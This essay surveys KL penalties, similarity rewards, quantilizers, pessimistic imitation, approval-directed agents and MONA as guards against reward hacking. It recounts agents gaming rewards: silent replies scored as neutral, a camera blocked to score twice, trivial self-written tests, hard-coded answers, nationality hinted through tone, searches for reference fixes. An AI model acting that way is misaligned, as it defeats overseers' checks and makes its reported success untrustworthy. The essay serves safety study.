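When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply at a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats, but after them Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently.

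GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting conversations with those of the untrained base model and judged the trained teacher better in 15.3 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat budget and 11.3 per cent with the 20-nat budget. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as common as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more common with 20, so a low average divergence per token can be misleading.

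With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can move a language model into a simple, unhelpful pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that the highest-reward policies are usually simple, and Mixtral is not the ideal learner the theorem assumes. The theorem proves only that a bad policy exists within the KL limit, not that training will find it. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when uncertain.

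An imitator that remains open to too many possibilities in new situations makes the brake too weak, but real imitators can also make it too strict by becoming too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to copy experts in simulated movement and hand-control tasks. The networks became more certain of their predictions in situations the experts had never visited, though the predictions were often poor. The penalty then pulled the agent strongly towards bad actions. Halving the spread of the imitator's predictions quadruples this pull.

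### Whether a similarity reward shares the flaw

On the training prompts, a similarity reward largely avoids the problem Cohen and colleagues describe, because it compares the output with what a person wrote instead of a model's estimate of what people might write. If developers had scored the silent teacher against a real teacher's replies, each silence would have had a similarity ratio of 0.

The theorem is worrying mainly when the highest reward goes to bad behaviour. It is less of a concern for a similarity reward, which is highest for the reference solution that a developer has already accepted. That protection disappears if the agent can search for the reference or tamper with the score. It weakens if developers add a test the agent can exploit, because a high enough test reward can outweigh the loss of similarity.

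A similarity reward has a comparable weakness in new situations. A model that always writes what a developer would write earns the same training reward as one that does so only until some new event occurs. The reward can't favour the first model, because the event never happens during training. But it doesn't encourage the second either, whereas the agent in the theorem earns more by changing its behaviour. A model trained on similarity might behave badly after such an event because of how it generalizes, but it wouldn't raise its similarity score by doing so.

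A KL penalty applied only during training also has this limitation. The theorem applies to a constraint that holds for as long as the agent runs, but most language models run without one after release.

Both brakes also depend on what the model writes during training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. They trained a small model to avoid offensive completions of a single prompt. The total probability of bad outputs fell quickly at first, then barely changed as such outputs became too rare to sample. Similarly, a strange exploit would earn a low similarity score only if the model wrote it during training.

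### KL penalties in current training

Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence as the consensus way to prevent over-optimization, and Zhao and colleagues note that developers often add a KL penalty. But *Nemotron-Cascade* left the penalty out of every stage of its reinforcement learning, including software repair.

*Nemotron-Cascade* compares training on human preferences with and without KL regularization. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the trained model scored 91.0 on the chat benchmark ArenaHard without the penalty and 90.0 with it. After an adjustment for writing style, the gap shrank to about 0.3 points. The runs also differed in how they averaged the loss and scaled the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

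Training was much less stable with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. All three runs in that comparison used a KL penalty. Averaging the loss differently and limiting extreme rewards extended the best stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The NVIDIA team recommends a KL penalty when training collapses early and considers it unnecessary when the reward is accurate enough. That advice concerns stability, but a model can learn to exploit a test during a stable run.

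A model trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to its base policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL regularization to train models on maths, science questions and tool use. These models stayed closer to their base policies than models trained with supervised fine-tuning did, and lost less of their ability at other tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it tends to find a successful policy near the base policy.

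Shenfeld and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the base policy, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. This divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment and 71 per cent in language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends using this measurement to estimate forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27 per cent of the variation.

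The toy experiment bears on similarity rewards because it had many correct answers. A small network had to identify whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, and reinforcement learning accepted every such answer. Fine-tuning on one arbitrary set of correct labels made the network forget more of an earlier task, recognizing clothes, than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to answer, fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

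A stored reference solution is also one of many correct answers, and nobody chooses it for being close to the base policy. In the one-line example at β = 0.1, the best policy is 1.07 nats from the base policy under the similarity reward, but only 0.01 nats away under the test. Similarity rewards might therefore cause more forgetting than tests, even though they seem more conservative.

There is little sign of this so far. The 14-billion-parameter *Nemotron-Cascade* model's scores on general knowledge, maths, chat and contest programming changed by less than one point after a software-repair stage that rewarded similarity. The team attributes most of these changes to ordinary variation between checkpoints and evaluations.

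## Safety proposals built on imitation

A KL penalty limits a model's average drift, so one rare action can become far more common as long as the average stays within the limit. Other safety proposals limit each action separately, or let the agent defer to a person. Like similarity rewards, they favour what trusted people already do, but their designers chose that preference deliberately and worked out what it guarantees.

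### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people might take in the same situation, weighted by how often they would take them. It then samples from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.01, a simple version works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution.
2. Rank them by an imperfect measure of success, such as the number of tests a program passes.
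3. Pick one of the top 100 at random.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted people. As q approaches zero, it tends toward picking the highest-scoring action they might conceivably take.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that always take the top-scoring action. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer that instead lowers cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. The plan might score well, but hardly anyone would try it, so a quantilizer rarely would either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably safe even if nobody can tell which one is rotten.

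The guarantee rests on one inequality. Sampling from the top fraction q makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

where D is the trusted distribution and Q is the quantilizer's. Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action, which can't be negative, and adding up gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

Suppose people cause a certain disaster once in a million decisions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1 per cent.

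Designers don't need to know what the disaster would be, because the bound holds for every possible cost function. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If an agent were more than 1/q times as likely as people to take some action, it would break the bound whenever that action was the harmful one. A quantilizer raises the probability of the best-scoring actions to this limit, which is the most an agent can safely do.

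A KL limit is much looser. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. An agent constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats of that distribution could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38 per cent of the time.

Some coding systems already have a similar bound. Choosing one of n sampled outputs, by any rule, makes each output at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample from the model. When Wei and colleagues sampled 500 patches for each bug and selected one, they couldn't have made any patch more than 500 times as likely. But nobody had established how often the trained model they sampled from wrote dangerous patches.

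### When the bound fails to protect

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution rarely causes harm. If 5 per cent of developers would write a line of code with a security hole, and that line passes more tests than the safe alternatives, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 could write it every time.

*Embedded Agency* also discusses where trusted distributions come from. Designers will usually have a model that imitates people, and the bound is then relative to the model's behavior, including its mistakes. If people never take a certain action but the model takes it once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it as often as once in 100.

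The measure of success can also be wrong in a way the bound doesn't cover. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides true performance into a measured score and an unmeasured remainder. If the remainder is never positive, and costs the people who demonstrate the task at most k on average, then

true performance ≥ measured score − k/q

With k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's true performance is at most 0.2 below its score. But people also do useful things that nobody measures, such as writing clear comments, and selecting for the measured score may discard those benefits. Carey shows that if the unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantilizer has no guarantee, while plain imitation still has one.

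Long tasks are harder still because the increase in risk can multiply with each decision. If an agent applies q = 0.1 separately to each of six decisions, a particular series of six actions can become 10⁶ times as likely. A disaster that needed all six actions and had a one-in-a-million chance could then become certain. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

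Quantilizing complete plans instead keeps the factor at 10 but gives up most of the benefit. In a task with 100 independent steps whose scores follow a bell curve, choosing from the best 1 per cent of actions at every step raises the average score by about 2.7 standard deviations per step. Choosing from the best 1 per cent of complete plans raises it by only 0.27 per step. On a long task, then, quantilizing complete plans barely improves on the people being copied, while quantilizing each step barely limits the system to what those people would do.

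Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations, each with a flawed reward:

- A car stuck between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its reward was for being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its reward was for leaning forwards.
- A pinball player earned the game's ordinary score, which it could raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited them in all three simulations, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. Compared with simple imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two simulations, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers in these tests were neural networks trained on the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that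 the theory describes. *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Pessimistic imitation

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models of how people behave, which lets a KL-regularized agent exploit the far-fetched ones. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

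Suppose a developer demonstrates the one-line task of finding the smallest item in a list. Two models of the developer have fitted everything so far equally well, but they make different predictions for a new situation.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return sorted(items)[0]` | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| `return min(items)` | 40% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
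| `return 3`, the exploit | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Ask the developer | | | | 50% |

If Model 1 is right, the developer would never hard-code the answer. An agent tied to the ordinary imitator can still hard-code it every time with a KL divergence from that imitator of log 4, or about 1.4 nats. The same behavior has an infinite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

The same argument works for any policy π. Call the pessimistic imitator ν and the real demonstrator μ. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, ν(a) can't exceed μ(a) for any action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

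KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

An agent that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the actual person, which an ordinary imitator couldn't guarantee. The guarantee requires that the agent can ask for help, because the imitator's probabilities for its own actions may add up to far less than 1. If the plausible models disagree completely, every action has a probability of zero and the agent can only ask.

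To decide which models are plausible, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank them by how well supported they are and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models, which makes the imitator safer but leads it to ask more often. If the correct model starts with a weight of w, the probability that it is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w. With a w of one in a million and an α of one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99 per cent.

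The imitator also provably asks for help less and less often. In a toy example, a travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant for three clients, who leave if the choices clearly don't follow their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for about 4 per cent of the clients' requests.

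The theory alone wouldn't have predicted such a good result. The theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking. With the toy example's settings and equal starting weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator always asks. The theorem shows that questions eventually become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

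The guarantee also assumes that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge both this and the fact that choosing α requires estimating the correct model's initial weight without knowing which model is correct.

When Cohen and colleagues applied the idea to KL regularization in 2024, nobody knew how to build a practical version. A language model gives one set of probabilities for the next token, not a list of every plausible explanation of its training data. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. But models trained on the same data in similar ways may make the same errors, in which case the minimum is no more cautious than one model's estimate. Cohen and colleagues regard such an ensemble as a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse it where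 mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Mimicry and approval

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has explored both imitation and a less restrictive alternative. In mimicry, designers train an agent until an observer can't tell its actions from a person's. The agent has to match the whole range of what people do, so a good mimic uses `min` as often as developers do, whereas a similarity reward favours the method most developers use.

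Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to be able to come up with the action. A developer who would always have sorted the list to find its smallest item can still recognize that `return min(items)` is correct and simpler, and that `return 3` is a cheat. A similarity reward measures how close a solution is to what the overseer would have written, so it can't use the overseer's ability to judge other solutions.

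Approval is also limited by the overseer's judgment. An agent that plays chess for its overseer's approval chooses moves that look good to the overseer, which may not be the best moves. A careless overseer may approve the near-copy that returns the second-smallest item.

Both methods depend on predicting what a person would do in situations where nobody has seen that person act. On Arbital, a website that covers AI alignment, Christiano relays an objection from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a predictive system might model people as taking and approving whatever maximizes some notion of utility. That rule could fit all the familiar cases and then recommend killing the users in an unfamiliar one. The objection resembles the theorem on KL limits. Pessimistic imitation addresses the problem by having the system ask for help whenever plausible explanations disagree. Mimicry and approval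 need a comparable safeguard.

### MONA

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, turns approval into a way of training agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. An agent can therefore learn a plan whose early steps look harmless and pay off in a way that no person foresaw. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The reward for each action is

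reward = immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight instead of from their results.

One experiment takes place on a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, which earns 1 point, and the camera then detects the box and ends the episode. But the agent can also block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so blocking the camera is worthwhile unless it takes more than about 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50.

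*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results of the original training runs from the team's published data and adds runs in which a trained model supplies the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

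Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, and the ideal overseer doesn't approve of it, so MONA never reinforces it. But the approval in that run came from a policy that already did the task properly. The result shows that MONA can teach a plan the overseer understands, which is easier than training an agent to do useful work when the overseer doesn't know the solution.

The trained overseer faced something closer to that problem. It rated each action by the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of cheating. The agent never cheated, but it usually failed to do the task. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and attributes the failures to insufficient training. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that has barely learned to push boxes may not have learned to block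 cameras.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

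In MONA, approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the right answer perfectly in this artificial dataset. In one variant, approval for the rewritten text depended on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, so the cheating that MONA had prevented returned.

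A similarity reward for a coding agent depends on the outcome, because the agent is scored when it submits its patch. Ordinary training then reinforces every step that led to a good score, including a search of the project's history for the developer's fix. An overseer who instead judged each command as the agent issued it could refuse to approve the search, and the patch's later match with the reference solution would not increase the reward for searching.

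But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues note that their model could still have hard-coded the answers its tests expected, as with `return 3`. Rewarding similarity to the developer's patch discourages this kind of exploit, so the two methods could complement each other.

### What the caution costs

Supporters of these methods accept some loss of ability in return for fewer surprises. The size of the loss depends on what the agent has to stay close to. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to cause a disaster, and the same limit applies to doing something brilliant. If one developer in a million would think of a much faster algorithm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts, and it never finds an algorithm that no person would think of.

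Training on human approval allows better performance than training on imitation, because people can recognize good ideas that they wouldn't have had. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA could exceed human performance for this reason. It would probably still have missed AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled top players in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect KL regularization to a pessimistic imitator to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

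Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimize less strongly would restrict all their planning and reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to short-sighted training with approval, which leaves an agent free to optimize within each step.

A loss of capability is easier to justify when nobody can check the result. People can reliably check who won a game of Go or whether a formal proof is valid. But if an agent changes a running computer system in a way its overseers don't understand, they may be unable to tell a brilliant solution from an exploit, so a preference for understandable actions is more useful there.

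Staying close to human behavior also protects less against mistakes that people often make. Imitation copies these mistakes, and a quantilizer makes them more frequent if they score well. Approval can filter out mistakes that the overseer recognizes, but not those the overseer shares.

### What a similarity reward borrows

A similarity reward shares the aim of these proposals but lacks their trusted distribution, their bound on harm and the option to abstain. It uses a real developer's solution to each training prompt, but we can't tell from one solution how often developers would choose the alternatives.

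Training on similarity can make an action common even if no trusted person would ever take it. Suppose 60 per cent of developers sort the list and the rest use `min`. If the model never samples the correct sorting line, training on similarity alone favours the incorrect line `return sorted(items)[1]`. A quantilizer based on those developers would never write that line, whatever the value of q.

Combining similarity with another reward doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do. Carey considers agents that choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and imitation. When actions vary continuously, any one action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so there is no bound on the harm it could do. Programs are discrete, but the probability of any one long program is so small that a bound based on it would be almost meaningless. A reward that combines test results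 with similarity to a reference solution therefore has the same weakness.

The model can't abstain either, because a similarity reward gives it no credit for asking a person. Developers could add a fixed reward for asking, such as 0.6, so that the model would ask whenever it expected a lower similarity score. But it would then ask whenever developers phrase their solutions in many different ways, even if all of them are safe, and it would submit a near-copy with a dangerous error without asking. A pessimistic imitator that knew how developers vary would act without asking despite the varied phrasing, and would never choose the dangerous near-copy if developers never write it.
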